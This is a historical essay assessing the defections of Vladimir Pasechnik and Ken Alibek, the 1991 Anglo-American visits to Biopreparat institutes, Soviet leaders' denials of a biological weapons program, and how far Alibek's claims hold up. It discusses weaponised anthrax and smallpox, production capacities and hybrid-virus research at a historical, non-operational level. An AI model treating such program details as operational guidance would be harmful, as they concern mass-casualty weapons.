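The Irish Times reports that officials were cautious about his information at first because the West knew so little about him. They could compare it with what they already had, and Davis says it substantiated what his staff had argued for years. The match was some evidence for Pasechnik's account, since he had never seen Western files. But analysts who have spent a decade trying to convince skeptics tend to welcome a witness who agrees with them, so the match alone could not prove much.

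The reaction in Moscow is better evidence, although the British knew little of it at the time. Alibek writes that when he broke the news, the head of Biopreparat and the minister of medical industry looked as if a close relative had died. Gorbachev ordered them to protect Biopreparat from further damage. A few weeks later, a group of officials decided to destroy everything connected with secret military work at Pasechnik's institute and make the institute truly civilian. One of the officials proposed killing Pasechnik, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion short.

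Soviet officials probably would not have dismantled part of a leading institute because of Pasechnik if he had nothing to reveal. Most of this account comes from Alibek, who wrote it after defecting himself. But internal Soviet documents published by Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that by December 1989 officials were debating how to answer foreign questions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

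### The visits of January 1991

The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990, and Gorbachev later invited them to send a joint team to Biopreparat. Kelly writes that the two governments chose four institutes that Pasechnik had known well and on which they had recent, detailed information. Negotiations over the terms took months and gave the Soviet side time to clean up.

Biopreparat had started preparing for inspectors well before Pasechnik left. Alibek, who was in charge of the preparations, says that by 1988 it had a manual that answered every question a visitor might ask, and employees were supposed to memorize the answers. A task force drew up plans for an imaginary defensive plant to explain why real laboratories needed such high levels of protection. Alibek rejected a report from a Biopreparat manager who warned that only the most gullible visitor would believe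 that the big fermenters and test chambers were for making pesticides.

Davis and Kelly were on the team, which spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. The hosts allowed no video, insisted on taking any photographs themselves, and used up hours with speeches.

The Institute of Immunology in Chekhov, south of Moscow, yielded the least evidence, and neither man reports a specific sign of weapons work there. Davis remembered that the guards wore civilian clothes and had guns on the guardroom wall, which is odd for an immunology institute but would suit any secret laboratory.

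At Obolensk, a much larger complex, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, saying that these areas were under quarantine. Kelly calls this excuse "spurious".

The visitors got into a heavy steel chamber that they believed the Soviets had used to test how explosions spread germs. It was dark, and the hosts said the bulb had gone or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small flashlight, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and held on for several minutes, apparently because he thought the flashlight was a secret device for taking samples. Inside, Davis saw that the steel door was badly dented. The hosts said workmen had hammered it because it hadn't fitted.

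The visitors found their most serious evidence at the virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. According to Kelly, technical staff admitted to doing research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Davis recalls that his group's tour stopped for an hour or more while their hosts made telephone calls. The officials never properly explained why the virus was there. The World Health Organization had agreed to let the Soviet Union keep smallpox only at an institute in Moscow, so the admission was damaging regardless of the purpose of the research.

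Alibek writes that, before the inspection, smallpox at Koltsovo worried him more than anything else an inspector might find. Biopreparat had considered moving the official Moscow smallpox collection to Koltsovo as an excuse for having the virus there, but the health ministry, which controlled the collection, refused.

At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the team found test chambers and milling machines. The staff said the chambers were for agricultural projects and the machines were for grinding salt. Kelly adds that the staff misrepresented their studies of plague. If Alibek is right that officials had decided to remove military work from the institute, they had not finished doing so 14 months later.

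The visits were a hard test of Pasechnik's honesty, because people he had told about these institutes then walked through them and would probably have noticed if he had made up anything major. Davis says the hosts knew that the team knew what was there. Hoffman writes that the visitors left even more suspicious that there was a massive weapons program, and Kelly concluded that the institutes had failed to give candid or credible accounts of much of their work.

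The visitors could not prove what the equipment was for. They had no chance to study documents, the two sides argued over taking samples, and the team had too little time to investigate any important question in detail. Davis and Kelly were also not neutral, since they had already spent months with Pasechnik. The lies and locked doors showed that the hosts were hiding something, but it might have been a secret defensive program.

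In 1992, Yeltsin's admission confirmed the purpose of the work, and Alibek defected and backed up Pasechnik's account. Urban reports that the Russian foreign ministry also gave the United Nations a declaration naming Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo among the places where the work had gone on. Even so, when Urban visited the Leningrad institute that December, its new director told him that it had never had direct contact with making biological weapons. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director, who, according to Pasechnik, used to run the institute's explosive test chamber.

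### When the public learned his name

Urban named Pasechnik in an article in *The Spectator* on 23 January 1993, alongside an interview for the BBC program *Newsnight*, and wrote that the British press had never mentioned him before. Saxon also wrote in Pasechnik's obituary that the British government let him speak in early 1993. By then he had been in Britain for more than three years and had a job at a government research laboratory. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that a British newspaper first publicly identified Pasechnik in 1994, which is at least a year too late.

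## Did Gorbachev and Shevardnadze know about the biological weapons program?

By mid-May 1990, Mikhail Gorbachev and Eduard Shevardnadze almost certainly both knew that the Soviet Union had built germ weapons in breach of the BWC. They went on telling Western leaders that it had none. It is harder to establish when each man found out, how much he understood about the size of the program, and whether he could have shut it down.

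Most of the evidence comes from Vitaly Katayev, a defense industry engineer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. He worked for Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the weapons industries for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists 20 boxes of his reports, memoranda and diaries, now held in California. Officials wrote many of these papers for each other while they were managing the secret, so they had less reason than a memoirist to try to look good to later readers. But Katayev could keep only the papers that reached him, and he can't have known everything Gorbachev heard in private.

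Two historians who have used the papers differ on Gorbachev's role. Hoffman wrote that his role before May 1990 is unclear, and that Soviet officials lied to their president as well as to foreigners. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* quotes Hoffman calling the program an "unexplained and difficult black hole" in Gorbachev's record. Leitenberg told Congress that the papers show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program and repeatedly denied it.

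Leitenberg and Hoffman disagree less than it seems. Leitenberg was talking about the denials of 1990 and 1991, and Hoffman accepts that Gorbachev had been told some details by then. Leitenberg also says that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev. The remaining dispute is mostly about the period before May 1990.

### The order to destroy the stockpile

In November 1986 the Politburo was already discussing the program, under the name "Special Problems". According to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides, negotiations on chemical weapons had prompted the discussion. Soviet leaders expected a chemical treaty to bring foreign inspectors, who presumably might have found germ-filled bombs or the machines for filling them. The Politburo set an 18-month timetable for destroying the stocks and the filling lines.

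It did not order an end to advanced research, and officials expected production to continue until mid-1991. Losing the stockpile would have done the program fairly little harm, since the reserve plants could have replaced it.

Anyone who understood and approved this plan knew that the Soviet Union had a stockpile, eleven years after the treaty banning it came into force. Gorbachev had led the Politburo since March 1985, and Shevardnadze had become a full member that summer, but Leitenberg's testimony doesn't name who took part in the discussions or quote anything Gorbachev said in them. Gorbachev probably knew by the end of 1986. He was negotiating about chemical weapons at the time, so it is hard to believe that he let an item called "Special Problems" pass without asking what the problems were. The 1986 discussions are much weaker evidence about Shevardnadze, because Soviet leaders often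 left weapons business to a few specialists, and a busy member might not have asked.

Alibek gives two more reasons to think that Gorbachev knew early. According to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books, Gorbachev's 1985 five-year plan included a $400 million plant in Mordovia for producing viruses, with a reactor for smallpox. This is only suggestive, because the plan covered the whole Soviet economy and Gorbachev could have approved it without reading about one factory. Alibek also recalls that Gorbachev ordered officials to protect Biopreparat after Pasechnik defected, which is stronger evidence. If Alibek is right, Gorbachev knew there was something to protect about six months before the first Western protest.

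### The quarrel over Sverdlovsk

A draft reference note of 19 December 1989 discusses the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Hoffman's guide to the documents names neither its author nor its recipient. According to the note, people at home and abroad kept asking about the outbreak, and senior officials had discussed how to answer and decided to keep blaming natural causes. The note also hints that the military compound might have been involved. So by then, at least some senior people were maintaining a story they had reason to doubt. The note does not show that Gorbachev or Shevardnadze was among them.

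On 5 January 1990, Shevardnadze's foreign ministry tried to change the story slightly. It sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution that proposed to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information about biological weapons with the Americans.

Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected on 10 January. He insisted that there had been no accident at the compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans, arguing that it would contradict the Soviet Union's past statements that it had never had biological weapons. This argument comes close to admitting that those statements were false, since an honest exchange could not have contradicted them if they were true.

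The foreign ministry backed down the next day. Viktor Karpov, one of Shevardnadze's deputies, blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the wording was removed from the draft. Katayev and another member of the Central Committee staff then complained that Karpov should never have circulated it, because he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. Their complaint strongly suggests that Karpov had such information.

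Karpov seems to have known a good deal. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission, the body that supervised Soviet weapons development, had written a reply to the Western protest. When Alibek brought it to Karpov later that year, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to the University of Maryland slides.

Hoffman concludes from the papers that Shevardnadze was aware of the concealment and took part in discussing it. For January 1990, this is likely but not certain. The draft came from his ministry, on a subject sensitive enough to involve the defense minister, and a deputy would normally have told Shevardnadze about it. But in the papers Hoffman describes from that month, Karpov, the deputy, answers for the ministry, so they are better evidence of his knowledge than of Shevardnadze's.

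### The protest of 14 May 1990

Bush had the first reports from Pasechnik's debriefing when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, but he did not mention them. The British and American governments waited until the following spring to confront Moscow, and historians give different dates for this.

In his congressional testimony, Leitenberg dates the joint protest to mid-March 1990. His slides date it to May, and one of them specifies 15 May. Hoffman says 14 May. The National Security Archive's *Washington/Camp David summit 30 years ago* (2020) also gives 14 May, but it takes the date from Hoffman, so it isn't independent support.

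The Soviet papers fit Hoffman's date. Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev about the program on 15 May, and Shevardnadze's staff, preparing his answer that summer, referred to questions the Americans had raised "in May and July". Leitenberg himself counts Western approaches from May. The March date is probably a slip, and the 15 May date may come from confusion with the date of Zaikov's letter.

The British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, and the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, delivered the protest together. Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, was one of the officials who received them, and he took detailed notes. The ambassadors told him that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. According to Leitenberg's slides, they also said they wanted no public discussion and hoped to settle the matter quietly.

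Bessmertnykh's notes show that the foreign ministry had the specific accusation on 14 May. Whatever Shevardnadze had known before, he could no longer treat the subject as an old dispute over whether tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

### Zaikov's letter

Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and on 15 May Zaikov sent a three-page letter to him and Shevardnadze. The letter is the most important document of the set because in it the official in charge gave both men an account of the program.

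Zaikov told Gorbachev and Shevardnadze that by 1985 the defense ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". A recipe was apparently a formulation of an agent for use in a weapon. Zaikov seems to have been roughly honest about the number, since Leitenberg says the Soviet Union had tested and approved 13 agents by 1990. That line alone was enough to show a reader that the Soviet Union had breached the BWC by developing biological weapons and ways of delivering them while it was a member.

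Hoffman calls Zaikov's account of the program's history and activities very selective, and Leitenberg found disinformation in it, along with a claim that the United States was doing the same thing. Zaikov's readers could learn from him that the program existed but couldn't rely on him for its scale.

Gorbachev might have requested the letter because he had not known about the program until then, but he might equally have known the outline and wanted details, or wanted an agreed version on paper before he faced the Americans. We can't tell which from the request alone, so Hoffman's caution about the earlier period is reasonable even if Gorbachev probably knew.

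Zaikov and Shevardnadze signed another paper on the same day, a note on the Soviet negotiating position. James Baker, the American secretary of state, was about to arrive in Moscow to prepare for a summit. Four other officials signed the note, including Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. The National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) records that the Politburo approved the note and a long set of instructions on 16 May.

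The instructions cover other weapons in great detail, down to the range of cruise missiles, the minimum weight of a tank and the tonnage of chemical agents, but they include only one short paragraph on biological weapons. Shevardnadze was to welcome the bilateral consultations that had begun, propose an agreement on openness to be drafted by the autumn, and promise to remove "existing concerns" as far as possible before a treaty conference in September 1991. The paragraph does not mention the protest or the program. Leitenberg's slides list four people as knowing everything about the program. They are Gorbachev, Zaikov, Kryuchkov and Yazov, and the last three were among the men who signed the covering note.

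### Shevardnadze's answers to Baker

On 17 May, Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing at Zagorsk, a town northeast of Moscow with a famous monastery and one of the defense ministry's germ weapons institutes. They rode in Shevardnadze's limousine with only their interpreters. On the way, Baker brought up biological weapons and handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew.

Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." If Shevardnadze had read Zaikov's letter, written two days earlier, this was a lie or very close to one. Hoffman points out that Shevardnadze spoke in the present tense. Perhaps he had persuaded himself that the weapons belonged to the past, since the armed forces had started destroying the stockpile. Baker told Bush that Shevardnadze seemed distracted and somewhat overwhelmed by the economy, Germany and unrest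 among the Soviet nationalities.

In July, Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, this time in Paris. A group of officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to prepare what Shevardnadze would say to Baker on 1 August in Irkutsk, near Lake Baikal. By the time he replied, he had had more than two months to look into the matter. He told the Americans, "We have no biological weapons."

Both the draft and the final version survive in translation. The officials left that sentence alone but strengthened the passage around it. In the draft, the Meselson Archive's *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), the political leadership had merely looked into whether the country was complying with the treaty. In the final text, the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, the leadership had also taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance.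 This was cleverer than a simple denial because the Politburo had indeed taken special decisions. Baker would not have guessed from what he heard that one of them, in 1986, was to destroy the stockpile.

Shevardnadze was also to say that no activity violated the treaty "at the present time". The qualification would have let him avoid lying about the past, but the statement was still untrue if Leitenberg is right that advanced research continued.

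The officials combined the denial with real offers. American specialists could visit any biological site Baker had named, and American scientists could work at those sites as early as that year. The final text adds a proposal for joint research on defense against germ weapons. It also mentions a possible law making it a crime to breach the convention, which would have implicated several people in Zaikov's office. The offer of visits led to the inspections of January 1991.

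Shevardnadze came close to admitting the deception in his memoirs. He wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive. Hoffman takes this as a reference to the Irkutsk talks. Shevardnadze didn't say when he learned the truth, so he could in theory have found out only after he spoke to Baker. But if others had tricked him into making a false statement, he would more likely have complained about being deceived. Together with Zaikov's letter, the passage makes it very hard to argue that he spoke in good faith.

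### Gorbachev's answers to Bush and Thatcher

Bush raised the biological weapons program with Gorbachev in private at Camp David on 2 June 1990. The National Security Archive notes that both the Soviet excerpt and the American memorandum of the talks omit this conversation.

The University of Maryland slides summarize what Gorbachev told Western leaders over the following months, without dating each remark. He first said that he didn't know but would find out. Later he said that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons and that he had heard the Americans did.

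Since Bush had not mentioned the program at Malta and the ambassadors' protest was the first formal one, Gorbachev almost certainly said all of this after Zaikov wrote to him. He could have been unsure about particular institutes, but he could not honestly have denied knowing of a program. His countercharge resembles Zaikov's claim about the Americans, so he may have taken it from the letter. If he did, he repeated Zaikov's false claim while concealing the program Zaikov had told him about.

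Leitenberg thinks Bush handled the matter badly. If the Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book are accurate, Bush kept saying he wasn't sure and did not personally deliver the CIA's ten-page summary of the evidence. Gorbachev may well have concluded that he could get away with denying the program, although the British were much tougher than Bush.

Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in the Kremlin on 8 June, six days after Camp David. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990* (2016) lists a separate Foreign Office briefing for her on biological weapons, dated 1 June, with background and suggested lines to take. The catalogue entry for the official record of the talks also lists biological weapons among the topics (the Foundation's *Soviet Union*, 2016). Both Leitenberg and the reviewer of Alibek's memoir say that Gorbachev denied to her that the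 program existed.

Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary, described the conversation in a confidential letter written the same day, *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin* (Powell, 1990). The published part of the letter stops before any discussion of the Soviet program, but it contains a remark that reads oddly now. While discussing German unification, Gorbachev told Thatcher that a united Germany should confirm that it had renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

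Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Bush, Thatcher, their foreign ministers, ambassadors or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. The Americans repeatedly handed over versions of the CIA's summary. These approaches can't show what either man knew in 1986, but they make ignorance a very poor excuse for the later denials, because each was another chance to ask Zaikov or Yazov hard questions using a list of American evidence.

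### How much did they understand, and could they have stopped it?

Shevardnadze probably never knew everything about the program. Leitenberg does not list him among the four people who did, and notes in his slides that in 1990 Shevardnadze had to make an effort to get more information for his dealings with Baker. According to The New York Review of Books, Alibek claimed that Shevardnadze did not know about Gorbachev's orders to increase production. The letters and talking points are compatible with that claim. They show that Shevardnadze knew about the program, but not that he knew how many people worked in it or what they were making.

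It is harder to say how well Gorbachev understood the program's scale. Leitenberg puts him among the four who knew everything, yet also says that the military lied to him and that the KGB controlled what information he received. Both can be true if "everything" means that no secret was formally closed to Gorbachev. He would still have depended on Zaikov and Yazov for the facts, and Zaikov's letter shows how they used that position. By the summer of 1990, though, the Americans had also given Gorbachev Pasechnik's account of a large program, which he may not have believed.

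Gorbachev had the formal authority to stop the program. The Politburo's deadline for destroying the stockpile would have fallen around May 1988, but the defense ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and Leitenberg says that destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. If it took three years to get the military to start destroying stocks it could replace, it would have resisted an order to close the laboratories much more strongly.

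Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to end the program mainly to his political weakness. In 1990 and 1991 he was losing Eastern Europe and the Baltic republics, food was short in Moscow, and Boris Yeltsin was challenging him for power. From late 1990 he relied on the army and the KGB, which he would have had to confront. The British and Americans held back partly because they didn't want to weaken him further.

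This explanation works well for 1990 and 1991 but less well for the years before. Between 1986 and 1989, Gorbachev was strong enough to make the same generals accept deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces. Foreign inspectors could count missiles and tanks, though, while to find out whether the people running a secret laboratory had obeyed him, he would have had to ask them. He may also have had more support than he used. Alibek believed that even Kryuchkov was willing to trade the program away in 1990, and that the managers of Biopreparat and their minister refused.

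The summary in *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) credits Gorbachev with trying to end the program. The 1986 order gives this some support, but a plan to destroy the weapons and keep the research looks at least as much like preparation for inspectors. None of the 1990 papers shows that Gorbachev ordered the whole program closed.

Shevardnadze had no authority over the laboratories, and in January 1990 his ministry had backed down within a day of Yazov's objection. But he didn't need control over the military to tell Baker the truth. He had admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar in October 1989. Nine months later he went to Irkutsk with an answer that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

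## What did Ken Alibek add, and which of his claims have held up?

Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, helped write the Soviet denials of 1990. By the end of 1992 he was in the United States, telling the CIA about the program he had helped to hide. He knew far more about it than Pasechnik did, and his account of the parts he managed has held up well. He was less reliable about missiles he never saw, and least reliable about foreign governments and terrorists.

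### From Stepnogorsk to Washington

Alibek was a Kazakh who trained as a military doctor and spent 13 years in provincial weapons laboratories. He successfully applied to run the new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. In 1987 he moved to Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, and the next spring, at 38, he became its youngest ever first deputy director. Alibek writes that he was an army colonel who never wore his uniform. He carried two sets of identity papers, one of which described him as a civilian.

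In that job, Alibek could see the work of dozens of institutes, whereas Pasechnik had run one. As part of it, he also hosted the British and American visitors in January 1991 and did his best to mislead them.

In December 1991 Alibek joined a return visit to suspected weapons sites in the United States. According to The New York Review of Books, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told him to come back with evidence of an American program regardless of what he saw. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek said that General Yevstigneyev of the army's germ weapons directorate had threatened to fire subordinates who found no such evidence.

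Alibek saw abandoned buildings and knew that Soviet intelligence had no other American sites to suggest, so he reported that the United States had no offensive program. Leitenberg likewise concluded that Soviet agencies never located one between 1971 and 1992.

Alibek left the army in January 1992 and Biopreparat in February. He told Connor (2003), in *Man versus microbe*, that his trip to America made him realize he had spent 17 years on work he should not have done. He went to Kazakhstan hoping to work for its new government, but found it just as interested in biological weapons. He said the KGB was following him, and he fled with his family to the United States.

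The part of Alibek's account about Kazakhstan rests on his word. Kazakhstan's government later dismantled the Stepnogorsk plant with American help, although it could have changed its mind by then. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books was harsher about Alibek's motives, writing that he "merely changed to the winning side". Alibek may have felt remorse and also seen that his career was over.

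The CIA debriefed Alibek for a year. The public first heard from him in February 1998, when he told The New York Times that Soviet plans had called for loading intercontinental missiles with hundreds of tons of anthrax and smaller amounts of plague and smallpox. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he also speculated that Russia was still developing new agents. A Russian spokesman repeated that Russia was strictly obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, came out in 1999.

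### How his claims compare with other evidence

Other people have since seen enough of the program to test much of what Alibek said. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* draws on visits to 16 Soviet sites and interviews with more than a hundred scientists. Members of the 1991 inspection team told a reviewer of Alibek's *Biohazard* that the book contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the scale of the Soviet effort.

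Leitenberg said at a talk in Washington that "some of Alibek is right, some is not", according to notes by Wellerstein (2012) in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The notes also record his warning to the audience against press stories and books based on Alibek.

| Claim | Verdict | How Alibek knew | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 sites took part in an offensive program | Corroborated | He helped run it | Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites |
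| Stepnogorsk could make anthrax on a huge scale | Corroborated | He had run the plant | American teams saw the equipment, according to Smithson |
| The Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon | Corroborated | He supervised the virus institute | Zilinskas lists it; staff at Koltsovo admitted smallpox research in 1991 |
| Scientists tried to create hybrid viruses | Corroborated | He supervised the institutes | Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe years of such work |
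| The program continued into 1992 | Corroborated | He worked there until February | Yeltsin admitted it |
| A new production line could make 80 to 100 tons of smallpox a year | Disputed | He was a senior manager | Experts consulted by The New York Review of Books thought the figure improbably high |
| The military armed intercontinental missiles with germs | Disputed | He attended planning meetings | Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead |
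| Russia was still developing new biological agents in 1998 | Unsupported | He was speculating, having left in 1992 | Zilinskas says outsiders cannot know |
| North Korea was developing smallpox as a weapon | Unsupported | He cited KGB reports | Connor gives no other source |
| Former colleagues offered their skills to Iraq and Iran | Unsupported | He did not show how he knew | Leitenberg reports virtually no proliferation |

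### The plants and institutes he managed

Many published figures for the size of the program are not fully independent of Alibek. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 47 facilities in the nonmilitary part alone, but uses him as a source. Smithson repeats the usual figure of about 65,000 employees, but cites Alibek's *Biohazard*. The inspectors' opinion is better evidence because they had visited some of the institutes before Alibek defected.

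The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made, or could make, in a year. American specialists were then able to check his claims at the Stepnogorsk plant, which they entered under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which Washington paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons. Smithson writes that such visits revealed "astonishing production capacities". One building at Stepnogorsk held ten fermenters, each four stories high. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) also concluded that the sites in Kazakhstan had played a key role in the Soviet program.

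Alibek still misled readers about how much the Stepnogorsk plant could produce. He wrote that it could make two tons of anthrax a day, which sounds like two tons of finished powder. A British inspector who had seen the plant told The New York Review of Books that the figure could only refer to spores suspended in water. Meselson estimated that the dried product would have come to no more than 90 pounds a day. That is still an enormous amount, but about a fiftieth of two tons.

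Stepnogorsk was also one of the reserve plants, so most of what it could have produced in a war was never made. Adding its capacity to the agents in storage gives a figure far larger than the real stockpile.

### Smallpox and hybrid viruses

Alibek's smallpox figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. He told PBS that the army kept about 20 tons at Zagorsk. His book says that by 1990 Biopreparat had perfected a production line that could make 80 to 100 tons a year. Smithson instead says that the Soviet Union made about 20 tons every year.

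No outsider measured any of this, so the tonnage remains unverified, but the case that smallpox was a Soviet weapon does not depend on it. The experts who doubted the largest figure argued that far less virus would have been enough. That objection is weak because the program routinely built more than it needed. The reviewer who reported their doubts also asked why a country with thousands of nuclear missiles wanted germs that could kill everyone several times over.

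Other insiders are better witnesses to the genetic research than Alibek because they did the work. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who later published a memoir, had proposed much of it. In 1975 a secret scientific council approved his plan to use genetic engineering to make germs more effective as weapons.

At a meeting in Obolensk in the fall of 1989, Sergei Popov, another Biopreparat scientist, presented the results of an animal experiment with an engineered germ. Alibek remembered the presentation and the video that went with it. Popov has since described the research publicly, so readers don't have to rely on Alibek's memory of it. The two men later worked together in Virginia, which makes Popov's more recent statements somewhat less independent.

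Alibek and others also said that scientists at Koltsovo had tried to combine smallpox with other viruses to make hybrids called chimeras. Lev Sandakhchiev, the institute's director, conceded only that his staff had made hybrids using vaccinia, the much milder virus in smallpox vaccine. That work could have been defensive. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded from their interviews that Soviet scientists had spent years trying to create chimeras for the weapons program.

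The evidence does not show that a chimera ever became a usable weapon. Smithson reports that one smallpox hybrid was tested in monkeys and that another "may have" existed, but that the program ran out of money before producing any. In 1990, Soviet stockpiles still held only older strains.

Alibek had to rely on what others told him about the program's origins, because he joined Biopreparat around 1975, about four years after the decision to expand it. He wrote that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Brezhnev to expand the program, and most of the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed also credited Ovchinnikov. Pasechnik told a similar story about a memorandum by Ovchinnikov, but Zilinskas notes that Pasechnik never read it and had heard about it from friends. The story is probably right, since a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute also said that Ovchinnikov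 had convinced the leadership. However, scientists who repeat what they heard at work don't independently confirm it.

### The meeting about missiles

Alibek's most alarming claim was that the Soviet Union had prepared to attack American cities with germs carried by the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile. The first chapter of *Biohazard* shows what he based this on.

Late in the winter of 1988, General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the army's germ weapons directorate, summoned Alibek to headquarters. Three colonels from the unit that armed bombers and missiles were there. Lebedinsky told Alibek that a decision had been made "at the highest levels" to put disease agents on the SS-18, and asked him how long the preparations would take. Alibek calculated the answer on a notepad. The colonels seemed pleased, and he never saw them again.

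If Alibek remembered this correctly, he had firsthand evidence that officers were planning such a weapon. Lebedinsky was his only source for what the leadership had decided, and he does not describe seeing a finished warhead. He writes that he had never met anyone from the colonels' unit before, and that Biopreparat gave little attention to the details of deployment.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18 missile. At his talk, Leitenberg said that the Soviets worked on the idea but eventually scrapped it. The meeting could therefore have happened as Alibek described even if the weapon never existed.

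Alibek also became more specific about the targets. In his PBS interview, he said "we can assume" they included cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In *Biohazard*, he wrote that those three cities and Seattle had come up at meetings after the first one. He may have remembered more while writing the book, but a careful questioner would have asked him which version was right.

Michael Weber, a retired American soldier with a specialist interest in such weapons, noticed a similar weakness. Commenting on Wellerstein's post, he wrote that he would not challenge Alibek's science but found him vague and often contradictory about munitions. A blog comment is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Alibek's career, which he spent in laboratories and factories rather than missile units.

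The missile claim still circulates. In a 2025 article, Smithson presents the 1988 decision as fact. The sources she lists for that part include *Biohazard* and the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who reject the claim that such a weapon was ever completed.

### Russia after 1992, North Korea and Iraq

Alibek could not have seen what happened in the Russian laboratories after he left, but other people supplied information about the rest of 1992. Leitenberg writes that, after further defections, the American and British governments said the program was still running that September.

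There is much less evidence for later years. When PBS asked in 1998 why Russia would not open its military laboratories, Alibek answered, "Because they conduct work in this area." He then said that nobody could tell what kind of work it was without going inside. He had good reasons for suspicion, including that officers from the old program still ran the sites, which Leitenberg confirms for the early 1990s. But his second answer was the better one, because the military might have kept the laboratories closed to hide past violations or out of habit.

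Alibek told Connor that KGB reports from 1987 described a North Korean effort to develop smallpox as a weapon, and he called the information "very precise". But the KGB had also told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was running an offensive program, and Alibek believed it until he went there. The KGB's reports on North Korea may have been more accurate, but he had no comparable way to check them.

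In *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that former colleagues had offered their services to Iraq, Iran and other hostile governments. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found no evidence for this in the book. Unemployed scientists may well have offered to work for Iraq, but that wouldn't show that Iraq hired them. Alibek told PBS that he doubted the Russian government itself would sell equipment or strains.

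Iraq had a biological weapons program before the Gulf War of 1991. Smithson describes it as largely the work of Iraqis, including a research chief with a British doctorate who began by surveying published literature. That program is not evidence that Soviet experts later helped Iraq. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American search teams found no biological weapons.

### Alibek as a paid expert

Alibek's public warnings went well beyond his experience. Running Biopreparat, a state program with tens of thousands of employees, had taught him a lot about what governments could do but much less about small groups. In 1998 he told PBS Frontline that sophisticated biological weapons were quite difficult to make, although terrorists might manage primitive ones. A year later, in the prologue to *Biohazard*, he wrote that biological weapons were "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use", without distinguishing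 sophisticated weapons from primitive ones.

Leitenberg became a leading critic of such warnings. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he complained that a 2005 exercise had assumed terrorists could easily make and spread a form of smallpox that neither superpower had ever produced. He answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether bioterrorism was one of the world's most pressing problems.

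By then Alibek had a financial stake in the question. In July 2007, David Willman of the Los Angeles Times reported that Alibek had sought to profit from the fears he helped raise, and that he had been influential in increasing American biodefense spending. Alibek said he and the organizations that hired him had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. Willman found that officials still valued Alibek's account of the Soviet program but questioned his more dramatic later claims, including those about Iraq.

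Alibek had defended his warnings before that investigation. In 2003 he told Connor that terrorists were very unlikely to have smallpox already but very likely to try to get it, and that governments needed to prepare. He had been calling for a national effort to develop medical defenses since at least 1998. He may have believed all this, and biodefense was an obvious career for someone with his training.

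The contracts are a reason to be cautious about Alibek's forecasts, but they can't explain what he told the CIA in 1992 and 1993, before he had a biodefense business to promote. He had other reasons to please his questioners then, since he had just arrived with his family and needed their protection. But they could check his account of Stepnogorsk by going there.

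## What did governments achieve with the defectors' information?

The American and British governments used what Pasechnik and Alibek told them to get inspectors into seven nominally civilian sites and to help push Boris Yeltsin into admitting the biological weapons program. Inspectors never got into the military laboratories at the program's center, and Washington believes the program still exists. The BWC gave the two governments no way to act on the defectors' information without Moscow's consent.

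### Why Washington and London kept quiet

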